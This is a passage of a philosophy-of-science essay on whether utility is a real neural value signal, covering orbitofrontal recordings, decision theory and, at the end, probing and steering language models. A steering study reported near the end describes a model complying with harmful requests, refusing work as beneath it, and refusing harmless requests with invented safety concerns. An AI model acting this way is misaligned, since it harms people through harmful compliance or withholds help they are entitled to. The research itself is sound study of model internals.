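Volz and Gigerenzer, in *The Brain is not “as-if”*, cite a review of 45 studies that tracked how people gather information before choosing, for example by recording their eye movements. The review found that people mostly used strategies without trade-offs. They typically made trade-offs only when there were few options and few features to compare, or after they had eliminated some options. Experiments on value cells usually offer two options that differ in one or two ways, so the value signals found there could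 be genuine and still be a poor guide to how people make choices with many options and features, such as choosing a flat.

Sripada concedes that someone following a heuristic doesn't choose directly by value, but replies that value helps explain which heuristic the person uses. People tend to adopt shortcuts that suit the problem, and in one model they learn which shortcut to use by weighing its accuracy against the time it takes. In four learning experiments, this model did better than simpler accounts of how people pick a strategy. But a brain could compute the value of a shortcut without ever computing the value of an option, such as a flat. That would give the realist a value signal, but not a utility for each option.

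Hayden and Niv also list decision by sampling among the theories that do without value computation. In this theory, people judge an amount by comparing it with other amounts they have encountered or can remember and counting how many it exceeds. Someone who remembers prizes of $0, $10, $20, $30 and $100 would rank a $50 prize above four of the five, while someone who remembers prizes of $0, $70, $80, $90 and $100 would rank it above only one. Sripada explains that such ranks encode which option is better but not how much better.

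A fixed scale of value predicts no difference between these two people, other things being equal. Range normalisation doesn't predict one either, because both remember prizes from $0 to $100, and $50 is halfway up that range. Researchers can therefore distinguish the effects of ranks from those of adapted values by keeping the highest and lowest amounts the same and changing only those in between.

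### Preferences made on demand

People often rank the same options differently depending on how they are asked, which shouldn't happen if they had one stored value for each option. In a typical preference reversal, people choose between a 90% chance of $10 and a 10% chance of $100. Many choose the likely $10 but, when asked to price each gamble, put a higher price on the unlikely $100. One explanation is that people pay more attention to the chance of winning when they choose, and more to the dollar amounts when they name a price in dollars.

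The psychologists Sarah Lichtenstein and Paul Slovic concluded that people construct their preferences when asked, rather than looking them up. On this view, people can give consistent answers without a stored scale, because they construct their preferences in much the same way each time. If this is right, changing the question can reverse how a person ranks two options, even when neither the options nor the person's needs have changed.

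Sripada answers that a reversal refutes only theories in which utility summarises a consistent set of preferences. A brain could still construct a value for each option at the moment of choice, through a process that depends on attention. Suppose an employer is equally likely to hire Ann, who has the better personality, or Bea, who works harder. Then Sue, who closely resembles Ann, also applies. In Sripada's model, the employer's attention moves back and forth between personality and work ethic, and each candidate accumulates an advantage while the employer is considering her strength. Because Ann and Sue have the same strength, they split the benefit of the time spent on personality, and the chances of being hired are roughly 25% for Ann, 25% for Sue and 50% for Bea. This is close to what researchers have observed in such choices.

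This explains well how a single scale can produce inconsistent choices, but it gives up the idea that the brain holds a stable value for Ann. Hayden and Niv also warn that if theorists can explain any choice by letting value depend on recent events, value explains nothing that the events don't already explain. The model Sripada describes avoids this problem because it specifies in advance how attention affects the result, unlike a theory that simply says the values must have changed.

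If people constructed values only when asked, value signals should be absent when nobody asks. *Bridging across functional models* (Pessiglione and Daunizeau, 2021) cites studies in which activity in the orbitofrontal cortex (OFC) followed how much people liked a painting while they were judging its age, though other studies have failed to find such automatic signals. *Automatic value learning results in counterproductive human behavior* (Ben-Artzi, Pereg and colleagues, 2026) reports that people can learn values automatically to their own disadvantage. Both findings suggest that people also form values without being asked.

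### How a swarm of bees chooses a home

When honeybees need a new home, scouts inspect possible sites, which differ in about twenty ways that matter, such as size, sunlight and safety from predators. According to Hayden and Niv, each scout checks only three or four of these, not very accurately. If the site seems good enough, the scout returns and signals the site's quality to the others. Sites then compete for supporters, and support attracts more support until one site wins.

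Suppose two sites start with 10 supporters each, and support grows each round by 50% for the better site and 30% for the worse. After six rounds, the better site has about 114 supporters and the worse has about 48. Anyone recording the swarm would find that the number of supporters rises with the site's quality and predicts the choice. Yet no bee has assessed a whole site, and the gap in support is far larger than the gap in quality.

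A defender of the common currency could fairly call the number of supporters a value signal, since it is a single quantity that tracks quality and decides the outcome. But the swarm never has a finished value for each site before the sites begin to compete. If brains work like this, competition should shape the signal for an option from early on, whereas brains that compute values first and compare them afterwards should have signals for each option's own value that don't depend on its rivals.

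Recordings give both predictions some support. Hayden and Niv cite experiments that presented options one at a time. Neurons' responses to the first option followed its value but also reflected how likely the animal was to choose it, and responses to the second followed the difference in value between the two. But in the juice experiments, offer value cells in OFC responded to a juice the same way regardless of which other juice was available.

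### A map of the task

OFC might also have a broader function, of which value is only one result. On the task-state theory, it represents what situation the animal is in and what is likely to follow. *Theory Change in Cognitive Neurobiology* illustrates this with a person waiting to cross a street. If they step out, the probability of reaching the far side is 0.6 and the probability of ending up in hospital is 0.4. If reaching the far side is worth 10 and hospital is worth −100, stepping out is worth 0.6 × 10 − 0.4 × 100 = −34. If the traffic stops and the risk of an accident falls to 0.01, the same calculation gives 8.9. Someone who represents the situation this way can work out the new value without having to learn it from experience.

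The theory predicts that OFC activity will differ between situations that have the same value. Zhou and colleagues describe an experiment in which rats smelled two alternating sequences of odours. Some positions in the two sequences had the same odour and reward, so the rat could tell which sequence it was in only from the earlier odours. OFC activity still differed between the sequences at those positions.

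It also predicts that animals can need OFC even when no reward is involved. In another experiment, rats first learned that two cues went together, without any reward. The experimenters later paired one of the cues with a reward. Normally, rats then expect a reward after the other cue too, but rats whose OFC had been silenced during the first stage did not. If OFC only computed economic value, silencing it at that stage should have had no effect.

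*Theory Change in Cognitive Neurobiology* traces how ideas about OFC have developed, from early findings that its neurons respond to tastes and rewards, through the value theory, to the task-state theory of the early 2010s. The last change came from old lesion results that the value theory explained badly, together with new mathematical models and rodent experiments, rather than from any new instrument. Some findings also fit the task-state theory poorly. Monkeys with extensive OFC damage could still follow a strategy that required keeping track of an unseen state, and other regions, including the hippocampus, also represent task states.

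The paper argues that what researchers think OFC computes affects which findings they treat as relevant. For instance, Padoa-Schioppa separates values used for choosing from values used for learning, and so sets aside lesion studies of learning that others count against the value theory. The distinction is legitimate, as the actor-critic method shows, but it narrows the value theory.

Pessiglione and Daunizeau think the two theories are compatible. In their model, one layer of OFC cells represents the features of an option or situation, and a second layer combines these into a value. Researchers should therefore be able to decode an animal's position in a task from OFC activity even if the region's purpose is to produce values. The model also explains why human scans show activity rising with value, although many single cells fire less as value increases. In simulations that matched the weak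 positive correlation between activity and value seen in people, only 50% to 66% of the cells had a positive correlation. In one set of recordings from monkeys, the figure was 54%.

The model's prediction of circular preferences is less well supported. Simulated damage produced them systematically by making an option's value depend on whether the network processed it first or second. Yu and colleagues later found that patients with ventromedial damage had unstable but transitive preferences. The model also doesn't explain why rats needed OFC to connect two cues when neither had any value. Knudsen and Wallis have proposed a compromise in which OFC sets or updates the values attached to task states that other regions represent, but animals with OFC damage can still initially learn which objects bring reward.

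## What the signals imply for realist and constructivist readings

Suppose future experiments prove beyond doubt that monkeys choose by comparing values in OFC. A constructivist could accept the result and still deny that those values are utilities, because the dispute involves three separate claims:

- The guidance claim: some state inside the agent guides its choices.
- The structure claim: that state is a magnitude whose spacing matches the spacing of the agent's utilities.
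- The truth claim: statements about the agent's utilities are true because of that magnitude.

Hardly anyone rejects the guidance claim, since something inside Friedman's billiards player produces the shots, and a learned policy would also count as a guiding state. Experiments can test the structure claim, and its best support so far comes from the dopamine cells whose responses followed utility curves measured from gambles. The truth claim concerns what makes it true that Bangkok has a utility of 3/4 for the traveller, which neural recordings cannot test directly.

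Someone could accept the other two claims and reject this one, as the example of a car shows. In a fixed gear, the engine's speed drives the car and is proportional to the car's speed on the road. But if the car is doing 60 miles an hour, that is true because of how fast it moves along the road. It would be just as true of an electric car moving that fast, or of the same car in another gear. A constructivist can think of value signals as engine speed. They cause the traveller's preferences and may even have the right spacing, but Bangkok's utility is 3/4 because of how the traveller ranks Bangkok against gambles.

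If the structure claim is false, anyone who accepts the truth claim would have to conclude that statements about people's utilities are false, however well they predict what people choose.

### Four places to look for utility

Neural realists accept all three claims and identify utility with the signal. They can point out that people measured temperature by the height of a liquid in a tube long before physicists discovered that the temperature of a gas depends on the average energy of its moving molecules. Physicists then concluded that thermometers had been measuring this energy all along. Economists may likewise have been measuring a brain signal through choices. Identifying utility with that signal would be worthwhile if the signal also explained things other than choice, such as how an animal learns and how eagerly it licks before a drink.

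The drawback is that utility can then exist only where the signal does. Petracca points out that habitual choices don't seem to require OFC, and that people decide about some goods on moral grounds, without OFC encoding how much they desire them. Suppose a shopper buys fair-trade coffee on principle. An economist would infer from the purchase that this coffee has higher utility for the shopper, but someone who identifies utility with a signal in OFC may have to say that utility played no part. Petracca makes a related objection to Padoa-Schioppa and Assad's claim that economic choice is essentially a choice between goods, not actions. In Petracca's view, they turned a finding about neurons into a definition that would exclude much of what economists study.

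Mentalists look for utility, or at least for preferences, in the mind. Dietrich and List compare preferences and beliefs to electrons and electromagnetic fields, which are real although nobody observes them directly. On their account, a state counts as a preference largely because it motivates the agent's actions. Brain recordings can be evidence about such states, much as tracks in a bubble chamber are evidence about electrons. Dietrich and List don't, however, want to reduce decision theory to neuroscience.

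A mentalist about preferences can still be a constructivist about utility. The traveller may really prefer Cardiff to Bangkok, and Bangkok to an even chance of Cardiff or Amsterdam, while the numbers 0, 3/4 and 1 merely summarise these preferences. Other mentalists hold that desires have strengths, which the numbers measure, and only these mentalists need anything like the structure claim.

Neuroscientists may also have found something that ordinary talk of beliefs and desires doesn't describe well. Philosophers have long debated, for example, whether judging that an act is right can move someone to do it without a desire to do what is right. Hartner (2014), in *From desire to subjective value*, compares traditional theories of motivation with the neuroscience of decision and finds them largely incompatible. Hartner concludes that scientists sometimes have to develop the concepts they need,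 instead of using data to choose between philosophers' existing theories. If every motive contributes to one subjective value before a choice, it may be a mistake to ask whether a belief or a desire produced the choice. Evidence that monkeys sometimes compare options one attribute at a time casts doubt on that premise, so it seems too early to give up the concept of desire.

In *Preferences* (2019), Francesco Guala argues that a preference is a disposition to choose one thing over another given certain beliefs, rather than a behaviour or a mental state. He imagines Tony, who prefers Pizza Vesuvio to Pizza Bella Napoli but goes to Bella Napoli because he believes Vesuvio is closed. Vincent goes to Bella Napoli because he prefers it. They make the same choice with opposite preferences, so a preference can't just be a choice. Guala also thinks that different mechanisms can produce the same disposition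 in different agents.

Circular preferences can have different causes. Suppose one committee member ranks three plans A, B, C, another ranks them B, C, A, and a third ranks them C, A, B. By two votes to one, the committee prefers A to B, B to C and C to A, even though each member's ranking is consistent. A single person can also have circular preferences, perhaps from attending to a different feature in each comparison, but no psychological explanation of that person's preferences would explain the committee's. Guala therefore compares preference to abstract concepts such as force in physics and fitness in biology, which cover many different mechanisms.

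Guala also thinks Dietrich and List make mentalism too easy to accept. If any state that motivates action is a mental state, economists have been talking about mental states all along, and so many of them would have little reason to object to mentalism. Guala thinks the real disagreement is over whether economists should study the psychology behind preferences. Dietrich and List's position is a little stronger than this suggests because, as Guala acknowledges, they treat a state's role as a sign that it is mental, not as all there is to being mental. They allow that mental states may also have features that only the person who has them can observe.

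On Guala's view, realism about preferences doesn't require a single neural quantity, and the temperature comparison fits this view well. Radiation in otherwise empty space has a temperature, even though there are no molecules there to move. If temperature can take such different physical forms, utility could be a value signal in a monkey and something else in a committee.

Constructivists treat the signal as a cause of the behaviour that utility describes, so they can accept that it exists and is interesting. They can also go on using utility for firms and committees, whatever neuroscientists discover, and they have an advantage in advising people. Okasha (2015), in *On the Interpretation of Decision Theory*, argues that it is better to treat utilities as psychologically real when describing how people choose, but that theories of how people ought to choose need the reading on which utilities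 merely represent preferences.

Advice on how to choose might need the constructivist reading. If utility is a real strength of desire, a cautious person can ask why it is rational to maximise its average instead of avoiding the worst outcome. Constructivists can answer that anyone whose preferences obey von Neumann and Morgenstern's axioms already ranks gambles by expected utility, because the theorist chose the numbers to make this true. The cautious person can still question the axioms, but can't accept them and object only to the averaging.

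Constructivists need not accept revealed preference theory, the stricter doctrine that preferences are nothing more than patterns of choice. Tony and Vincent are a problem for that doctrine because we can infer their preferences from their choices only if we know their beliefs. *The Specter of Revealed Preference Theory* (Beck, 2024) examines and rejects three recent strategies for rescuing the doctrine. Constructivists can avoid the problem by deriving utilities from preferences, whether these are mental states or dispositions.

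### Fumagalli's case against a "true" utility

Roberto Fumagalli makes the most sustained attack on neural realism in *Philosophical Foundations of Neuroeconomics* (2011) and *The Futile Search for True Utility* (2013). He first distinguishes three things that researchers call utility. Decision utility is the mathematical representation of preferences. Experienced utility is pleasure and pain. Neural utility is a value signal that researchers hope to measure in the brain. Fumagalli calls the last two "true utility" because their supporters usually take them to be objective quantities.

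Decision utility can conflict with the total of moment-to-moment experience. If a three-minute medical procedure causes pain of 4, 8 and 8 out of 10 in successive minutes, adding a fourth minute at 4 raises the total from 20 to 24. But people's memories mostly reflect the average of the worst moment and the last one, which falls from 8 to 6. Fumagalli cites studies in which people typically preferred to repeat the experience they remembered as better, even when it had contained more discomfort. The longer procedure would then have the higher decision utility, despite involving more total pain.

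Fumagalli argues that a brain scan cannot settle which of the two is the person's true utility, because researchers can identify a utility signal only by comparing brain activity with something they already know how to interpret, such as choices or reports of satisfaction. They will find a signal that favours the longer procedure if they look for activity that matches choices, and one that favours the shorter if they look for activity that matches pain reports at each moment. Either way, they have decided which measure counts as utility before looking at the brain. Fumagalli quotes the economist Douglas Bernheim, who wonders why anyone would use a scan to make a noisy prediction of what people will say about their happiness when one could just ask them.

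The brain data are also ambiguous. Activity at a given moment might reflect a present feeling, the memory of an earlier one or the expectation of a later one, and remembering or anticipating produces activity of its own. Researchers then need a rule for combining the activity over time, and different rules may fit the data equally well. Petracca finds this argument persuasive and thinks neural utility has added new uncertainties to the older concepts instead of making them more precise.

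Finally, Fumagalli argues that even a perfect measure of neural utility wouldn't tell anyone what to do. Most people think their lives go better if they have freedom and real achievements, even if that means less pleasure. Addictive drugs can produce intense activity in reward circuits while ruining users' lives. Even someone who thinks only pleasure matters has to make value judgements about whether to maximise it in the moment, in anticipation or in memory, and over what period. Fumagalli's later article, *(F)utility Exposed* (2019), draws the same conclusion about public policy: solving the measurement problems would not enable neuropsychological measures of utility to inform welfare analysis directly.

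Utilities cannot be compared between people, and brain measurements may not solve this problem. In an example of Fumagalli's, Adam says he "really liked" the forbidden fruit and Eve says she "liked" it, but Adam may just use stronger words for the same enjoyment. Spikes per second are the same unit in every brain. But if human cells show range adaptation, as monkeys' do, Adam's could fire faster than Eve's merely because the fruit he had been eating varied less in value.

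### How Glimcher could reply

Fumagalli quotes a passage in which Glimcher writes that people who obey the axioms of expected utility do so "because they neurally represent something having the properties of utility". This is a claim about what causes choices. It doesn't depend on finding a single correct meaning of "utility", and it could be correct even if the signal often led people to make ruinous choices. So Glimcher could concede most of the argument about value judgements, but he would then have to give up, or defend separately, his hope that brain measurements will one day allow objective comparisons of people's welfare.

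He could reply to the argument about choosing a signal that scientists start by calibrating a new instrument against an old one. People trusted early thermometers partly because the readings rose when things felt warmer, but we now trust a thermometer over our hands. On a winter morning, a metal railing feels colder than a wooden one, but a thermometer shows that they are equally cold. Similarly, researchers could calibrate a neural measure on some choices and then use it to predict others, or to show that a particular choice was a slip.

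Fumagalli anticipates part of this reply and answers that researchers would still need behaviour or reports to identify the signal. That is true, but researchers also needed sensations of warmth to identify what thermometers measured, and people still came to use thermometers to correct those sensations. They could do so because different kinds of thermometer agreed with one another and their readings fitted physical laws that explained much more than sensations. Neural measures of value have only a little support of this kind, from the experiments on monkeys' licking and on dopamine cells. Researchers have not yet shown that one signal accounts for all of these findings, so they have little basis for using it to overrule someone's choices.

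Fumagalli also objects that a firing rate is a different sort of quantity from decision utility, because only the firing rate is cardinal, meaning that its intervals have a definite size. This is right for utilities that only rank options, but too strong for utilities derived from gambles. Glimcher's straight-line rule already allows for the arbitrary zero and unit of those utilities.

The other objection adapts a remark by the philosopher Donald Davidson. According to Fumagalli, the consistency requirements of decision utility "have no echo" in the theory of how brains work. Caplin and Dean's axioms for dopamine responses are something of an echo, since they are consistency requirements on brain activity. But a person with circular preferences has arguably made a mistake and may want to reconsider, whereas dopamine cells that violated an axiom would only show that a scientific model was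 wrong.

Neuroeconomists' disagreements with one another are a better reason for caution. Fumagalli lists models in which choices result from a "hot" and a "cold" mode of the brain, from a short-run and a long-run self, or from emotional and deliberative systems. An economist can use one of these as an as-if description without rejecting the others, but a realist model is correct only if the processes in it exist and work roughly as described. Most of the models must therefore be wrong if taken literally. That doesn't show that the search for a correct one is futile, and Fumagalli wrote before the experiments in which electrical stimulation of OFC shifted monkeys' choices in a predicted direction.

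### Two test cases

The four positions sound closer than they are until one asks them about particular agents. Take two travellers, Ada and Ben, who make exactly the same choices among cities and gambles but whose brains work differently:

| | Amsterdam | Bangkok | Cardiff | How the brain values a gamble |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ada's signal | 0 | 0.75 | 1 | Multiplies each signal by its chance and adds the results |
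| Ben's signal | 1 | 5.6 | 10 | Raises each signal to the power of its chance and multiplies the results |

For a 3/4 chance of Cardiff and a 1/4 chance of Amsterdam, Ada's brain produces a signal of 0.75 and Ben's produces one of about 5.6. Both are therefore indifferent between this gamble and Bangkok. Ben's signal for any option is 10 raised to the power of Ada's, so they always rank options the same way.

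Now take Dina, whose signal is 50 for Amsterdam, 40 for Bangkok and 10 for Cardiff, but who books Cardiff every time. She knows that all three cities are available, so she isn't in Tony's situation, and the mismatch is too regular to be noise. The four positions describe these people's utilities as follows:

| | Ada and Ben | Dina |
|---|---|---|
| Neural realist | Different, unless the linking rule allows for how each brain uses its signal | Highest for Amsterdam |
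| Mentalist | The same, if the signals play the same part in motivating them | Highest for whichever city she is most motivated to choose |
| Dispositional realist | The same | Highest for Cardiff, unless something is blocking a tendency to choose Amsterdam |
| Constructivist | The same | Highest for Cardiff |

If a neural realist reads utilities straight off the signal, Ben's utilities differ from Ada's, because his signal for Bangkok is only about halfway between the other two. This has the odd result that Ben doesn't maximise expected utility even though he obeys every axiom. It seems more sensible to convert Ben's signals by taking logarithms, which gives 0, 0.75 and 1. Elliott discusses a parallel case about degrees of belief, where one set of numbers combines by addition and another by multiplication, but both yield the same preferences. Elliott favours a "structural realism" on which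 the two sets can describe the same beliefs, since beliefs aren't numbers and are probably patterns of connections between neurons.

If a neural realist takes the same view of utility, the signal counts as utility only together with what the rest of the brain does with it. Range adaptation also suggests this.

A third traveller, Cleo, is a harder case for the neural realist. She makes the same choices as Ada and Ben by following a learned policy, and no part of her brain holds a value for each city. A neural realist has to say that Cleo has no utilities, although an economist would assign her the same ones as Ada. The constructivist and the dispositional realist would judge Cleo as they judge Ada and Ben, provided that she would also agree with Ada about offers that neither has yet received. Mentalists could disagree about Cleo. She has the same preferences as Ada if motivating choice is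 what matters, but she may not have desires of different strengths.

Dina's strong signal for Amsterdam might be evidence that she keeps choosing what she doesn't really want, as we sometimes say people do. That would support the neural realist, who still has to explain why this signal, and not whatever sends her to Cardiff, measures what she wants. If subjective value must agree with choice by definition, Dina's signal is not subjective value, and such a case is impossible. The case is possible if the signal counts as value for some other reason, perhaps because it changes with her appetites or trains her expectations. But then the signal isn't guiding her choices, and the theory that people choose as they do because of it is false of her.

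The other realists need to know more about Dina. If she books Amsterdam whenever something interrupts her routine, a dispositional realist could say that she has a standing preference for Amsterdam which habit blocks, just as packing material stops a fragile glass from breaking. A mentalist could say that she has a desire for Amsterdam which habit overrides. If nothing ever gets her to Amsterdam, it is hard to see what either would gain by insisting that she prefers it. The signal might instead measure experienced utility, meaning how much she would enjoy the city.

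### Whether higher utility can explain a choice

People often explain a choice by saying, "She chose it because it had higher utility." For a constructivist, Cardiff has the higher utility because the traveller prefers it, so its utility can't also be why she prefers it. We may still learn from the explanation that her choice fits a wider pattern, which helps us predict her next one.

A dispositional realist can get a little more explanation out of utility. A glass that breaks because it is fragile is different from one that breaks because someone hit it with a hammer, even if we don't know what makes glass fragile. Likewise, saying that Vincent chose Bella Napoli because it had higher utility for him rules out that he was avoiding a restaurant he thought was closed, as Tony was. Guala sees a division of labour in which choice theory explains behaviour by preferences and psychology explains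 the preferences.

If utility is a real brain signal, it could causally explain a choice, but what it explains depends on the choice. Suppose the traveller's signals are 10 for Amsterdam, 40 for Bangkok and 50 for Cardiff, and her brain averages them as expected utility requires. If she picks Cardiff over Bangkok, she does so because Cardiff's signal was stronger. The size of the gap makes no difference, so a ranked list would explain the choice equally well.

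Now she turns down a gamble with a 60% chance of Cardiff and a 40% chance of Amsterdam, and takes Bangkok for certain. The gamble's expected value is 0.6 × 50 + 0.4 × 10 = 34, and Bangkok's signal is 40. If Bangkok's signal had been 30, she would have taken the gamble, even with the cities in the same order. Her choice depends on the spacing between the signals, so "because it had higher expected utility" explains it in a way that no ranking of the cities could. Experiments on choices between sure amounts of juice support explanations of the first kind. To support the second kind, researchers would have to change a signal's strength and show that the animal's choices between gambles shift by the predicted amount.

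Even then, describing the mechanism might explain more than mentioning utility. Craver and Alexandrova (2008), in *No revolution necessary*, argue that neuroeconomists should look for mechanisms, neither replacing economics nor leaving it unchanged. They expect the field to prove its worth by changing how economists think about decisions or how neuroscientists think about the brain. One way to do so, which Fumagalli takes from their paper, is to show that an apparently single phenomenon is really several, with different mechanisms. Economists' "hyperbolic discounting", in which people are especially impatient about short delays, may be an example.

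"Utility" could also be a word that covers more than one mechanism. If some values guide choices and others only train expectations, as the rat experiments suggest, "it had higher utility" is ambiguous until someone says which values are meant. Craver and Alexandrova's approach doesn't depend on the realist being right. Economists would learn something useful from discovering that the word covers two mechanisms.

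An everyday explanation would be that the traveller chose Cardiff because her sister lives there, which mentions neither signals nor utilities. Most philosophers who work on decision theory think the theory should help to give such explanations, and that it can do so only if utilities are mental states. Johanna Thoma, in *Folk Psychology and the Interpretation of Decision Theory* (2021), disagrees with the second claim and argues that even those who want such explanations should interpret preference and utility in terms of behaviour. The example gives Thoma's view some support, because where the sister lives explains the choice, and the number 1 assigned to Cardiff adds nothing to that explanation.

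The signal and the sister could both explain the booking, because the signal would be part of how the traveller's fondness for her sister leads to it. If the sister moved to Bangkok, the signal for Bangkok should rise and the traveller should start going there instead. A constructivist could accept all of this and object only to calling the signal "utility". That objection would be stronger if the signal only ranked the cities. If the gaps between its values also determined which gambles the traveller took, the signal would play the role Bernoulli gave to utility, and the constructivist would be defending a definition more than disputing a fact about the traveller.

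## Value signals inside language models

A language model is a neural network that developers train to continue text and then, usually, to act as a helpful assistant. When asked to pick one of two tasks, many models choose consistently enough for researchers to fit utilities to their choices, as they do with monkeys' choices. Anyone who has a copy of a model can record every number it computes. Researchers have used such recordings to look for value signals inside models, and the five tests for value signals in the brain apply to these signals too.

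### Recording from a model and stimulating it

A model splits text into tokens, which are words or parts of words, and passes them through dozens of layers of calculation. After each layer, every token has a list of several thousand numbers, called activations. The model uses the last layer's activations to compute a score for each token that could come next.

A linear probe is a weighted sum of activations that researchers fit to predict some quantity, such as how much the model prefers a task. Suppose each token had only two activations and the best weights were 2 and −1. A task with activations of 3 and 1 would score 2 × 3 − 1 × 1 = 5. Steering means changing the activations while the model runs. Adding half of each weight to that task's activations makes them 4 and 0.5, which raises the score to 7.5. If the model then picks the task more often, the activation pattern the probe measures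 can affect the model's choices.

Probing a model is like recording from neurons, and steering it is like stimulating them. But a probe has thousands of adjustable weights, so it can easily find a quantity that the model never uses. The same may be true of the weighted patterns that Kimmel and colleagues found across OFC cells.

### Utilities fitted to a model's choices

Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Utility Engineering*, described 500 possible states of the world, such as "You receive a pet parrot", to 23 language models. They repeatedly asked each model which of two states it would prefer, in both orders. They then fitted a random utility model with bell-curve noise:

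P(*x* over *y*) = Φ((*μ*<sub>x</sub> − *μ*<sub>y</sub>) / √(*σ*<sub>x</sub>² + *σ*<sub>y</sub>²)).

Each *μ* is an outcome's average utility, each *σ*² is the variance of that utility, and Φ converts a number of standard deviations into a probability. If the averages are 2 and 1 and both variances are 0.5, the model should choose *x* about 84% of the time. Larger models' choices fitted this formula better. In the largest, preferences were circular in fewer than 1% of the sampled triples of outcomes.

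The researchers next trained linear probes to predict each outcome's utility from the model's activations. In larger models, the predicted utilities accounted for choices almost as well as the directly fitted utilities. Mazeika and colleagues call this direct evidence of utility representations, similar to what researchers have observed in other species, and cite Stauffer and colleagues' dopamine recordings.

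Comparing probes to dopamine cells makes the evidence from probes look stronger than it is, because researchers choose a probe's weights to fit the utilities, whereas Stauffer and colleagues could not adjust the cells to fit the monkeys' utility curves. A closer parallel is the decoder that Rich and Wallis trained on monkey orbitofrontal cortex, which could have succeeded by identifying each outcome without representing its value.

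### Identifying the signal

In *Probing Persona-Dependent Preferences in Language Models*, Gilg, Beckmann and colleagues (2026) had language models pick one of two tasks and then do it, so the choices had consequences. They studied Google's Gemma-3-27B and Alibaba's Qwen-3.5-122B, which anyone can download. The 6,000 tasks ranged from maths problems and stories to requests for help with crimes. The researchers fitted a utility to each task, trained a probe on 4,000 tasks, tuned it on another 1,000 and tested it on the last 1,000.

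The probe read the model's activations at the end of a message containing a single task. The model had no other task to compare it with at that point, so the probe could not have been detecting a choice the model had already made. The probe's scores for new tasks correlated with the tasks' utilities at 0.87 in Gemma and 0.94 in Qwen. When the researchers excluded a whole topic from training and tested the probe on it, the correlations were 0.83 in Gemma and 0.87 in Qwen.

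A probe could do well by recognising what a task is about. If a model likes maths, a probe that detects maths problems will predict many of its choices. To check this, Gilg and colleagues trained the same kind of probe on a text encoder, a separate network that represents the content of a text. This probe predicted the utilities less well than the probes on Gemma and Qwen, especially for topics left out of training. *Models have linear representations of what tasks they like*, an earlier write-up of the project, used a much smaller text encoder and reports a correlation of 0.35 on new topics, against 0.82 for Gemma. But it also reports 0.63 for Gemma before any assistant training. That version doesn't have preferences in the same way, so the probe may partly read features that exist before the preferences do.

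The researchers also changed the model's preferences with prompts such as "You adore cheese" and measured how far each prompt shifted the probe's scores and the model's choices. For tasks on the subject of the prompt, the two shifts correlated at about 0.95. In a harder version, the prompt was about cheese but the task was a maths problem about cheese, so the model's liking for one could conflict with its dislike of the other. The correlation was still 0.86. In a subtler version, the researchers changed one sentence of a ten-sentence biography from fascination with a topic to boredom with it. They then ranked 50 tasks by the difference in probe score between the two biographies. The task matching the topic came first in 36 of 40 comparisons for Gemma and 26 of 28 for Qwen.

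These experiments resemble the ones in which monkeys drank their fill of a juice, because the option stays the same while its value changes. But the model, unlike the monkeys, is told about the change in words. A signal that combined "this task is about cheese" with "the text calls cheese good" would therefore pass all three versions.

High accuracy can also come from a flaw in the test. Kirin (2026), in *Reading Human Preference from Looped Transformer Internal States*, withdrew an earlier claim that a small network reading a model's activations could identify, 95.2% of the time, which of two replies a person had preferred. In the original test, the preferred reply always came first, and the network had learned to favour the first reply. When Kirin put the preferred reply second, accuracy fell to 19.2%. Averaging over both orders gave 64.7%. A network can therefore seem to detect preference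 when it is partly detecting position. However, Kirin was predicting people's preferences, not the model's own, and Gilg and colleagues randomised the order of tasks when they measured utilities.

### One scale for different tasks

The tests on new topics also help show whether the model uses a common currency. The Dublin experiment split each category of goods into high and low separately, but Gilg and colleagues fitted all their utilities on one scale, from choices between tasks of every kind, and pooled the probe's predictions across the topics they had left out. If the signal's zero or unit had been different for maths than for fiction, the pooled correlation would have been lower. A correlation of 0.83 doesn't show that equally attractive tasks produce equal signals, but it is better evidence for a common scale than the decoding of human brain scans provides.

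The researchers also removed the probe's direction from Gemma's activations, trained a new probe on what remained, and repeated this several times. Predictions for familiar topics hardly got worse, but predictions for new topics collapsed after the first removal. Many patterns in the activations therefore predict preferences through topic-specific clues, while one works across topics.

It is less clear what that pattern measures. The same probe scored true statements higher than false ones, by about 1.9 standard deviations in Gemma and 1.3 in Qwen. Steering Gemma in the positive direction made it comply with 65% of harmful requests instead of none, and sometimes turn down work as beneath it. Steering it in the negative direction made it refuse harmless requests and invent safety concerns to justify the refusals. The pattern might therefore represent general approval or willingness. We would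 expect a common currency to cover many things, but whether a statement is acceptable differs from how much the model favours a task.

Research on emotions in language models faces the same difficulty as human brain scans in separating value from salience. Using stories about characters who felt each emotion, Anthropic's researchers found directions in the activations of Claude Sonnet 4.5 that correspond to 171 emotion concepts. *Language Models Act on Hidden Valence* (Berg and Kaiser, 2026) cites this study as showing that the emotion directions predict and influence the model's preferences. But *Functional Emotions or Situational Contexts?* (Peiris, 2026) reports figures from Anthropic's later system card for Claude Mythos Preview, in which emotion activity on preferred tasks correlated with arousal, or intensity, at 0.35 to 0.43 across models, but with pleasantness at only −0.14 to 0.22.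 Anthropic concluded that the probes tracked heightened engagement instead of positive feeling.

Peiris argues more broadly that a model might represent situations, such as an agent running out of options, and that a probe built from human emotion words would pick up whatever part of this representation correlates with those words. Steering along an emotion direction could then change behaviour without emotion being the cause. Probes fitted to choices don't depend on emotion words, but they can also pick up something that only correlates with preference.

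### Matching the scale to utility

Mazeika and colleagues' formula gives the spacing of utilities without gambles, because it treats a more reliable preference as a larger gap. This works only if the noise in the models' choices has the shape the formula assumes. To test the spacing independently, they offered the models lotteries, such as a 50% chance of $100 and a 50% chance of nothing, and fitted utilities to these as well. The more capable the model, the closer a lottery's utility came to the average utility of its prizes. The same was true when the model had to judge the probabilities itself. For instance, the utility of a Democrat winning the US presidency in 2028 was roughly the average of the utilities of individual Democratic candidates winning, weighted by how likely the model judged each win to be.

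This is evidence that the models' choices approximately follow the expected-utility rule, but it only compares fitted utilities with one another, not with anything inside the model. To test the model's internal representations, researchers could train a probe only on guaranteed outcomes and check whether its score for a lottery equals the probability-weighted average of its scores for the prizes.

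In *Steering Risk Preferences in Large Language Models*, Zhu, Yan and Griffiths (2025) connected a model's choices between gambles with its activations. They had the small model Gemma-2-9B make 3,000 choices between gambles with different chances of paying $0, $50 or $100, each time pairing the gamble it chose with a new one. From these choices they estimated how strongly the model favoured each mix of chances, then fitted a direction in its activations to the estimates. Adding this direction to the activations made the model more willing to take risks, such as choosing an 80% chance of $4,000 over a certain $3,000, and subtracting it made the model more cautious.

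The direction probably doesn't encode value. Zhu and colleagues added it to every token, so it acted on both options, and raising the value of both options equally should leave the choice unchanged. The direction more likely encodes riskiness or alters how the model weighs prizes against chances. Neither would show that the model assigns options values spaced like utilities.

### Steering a choice

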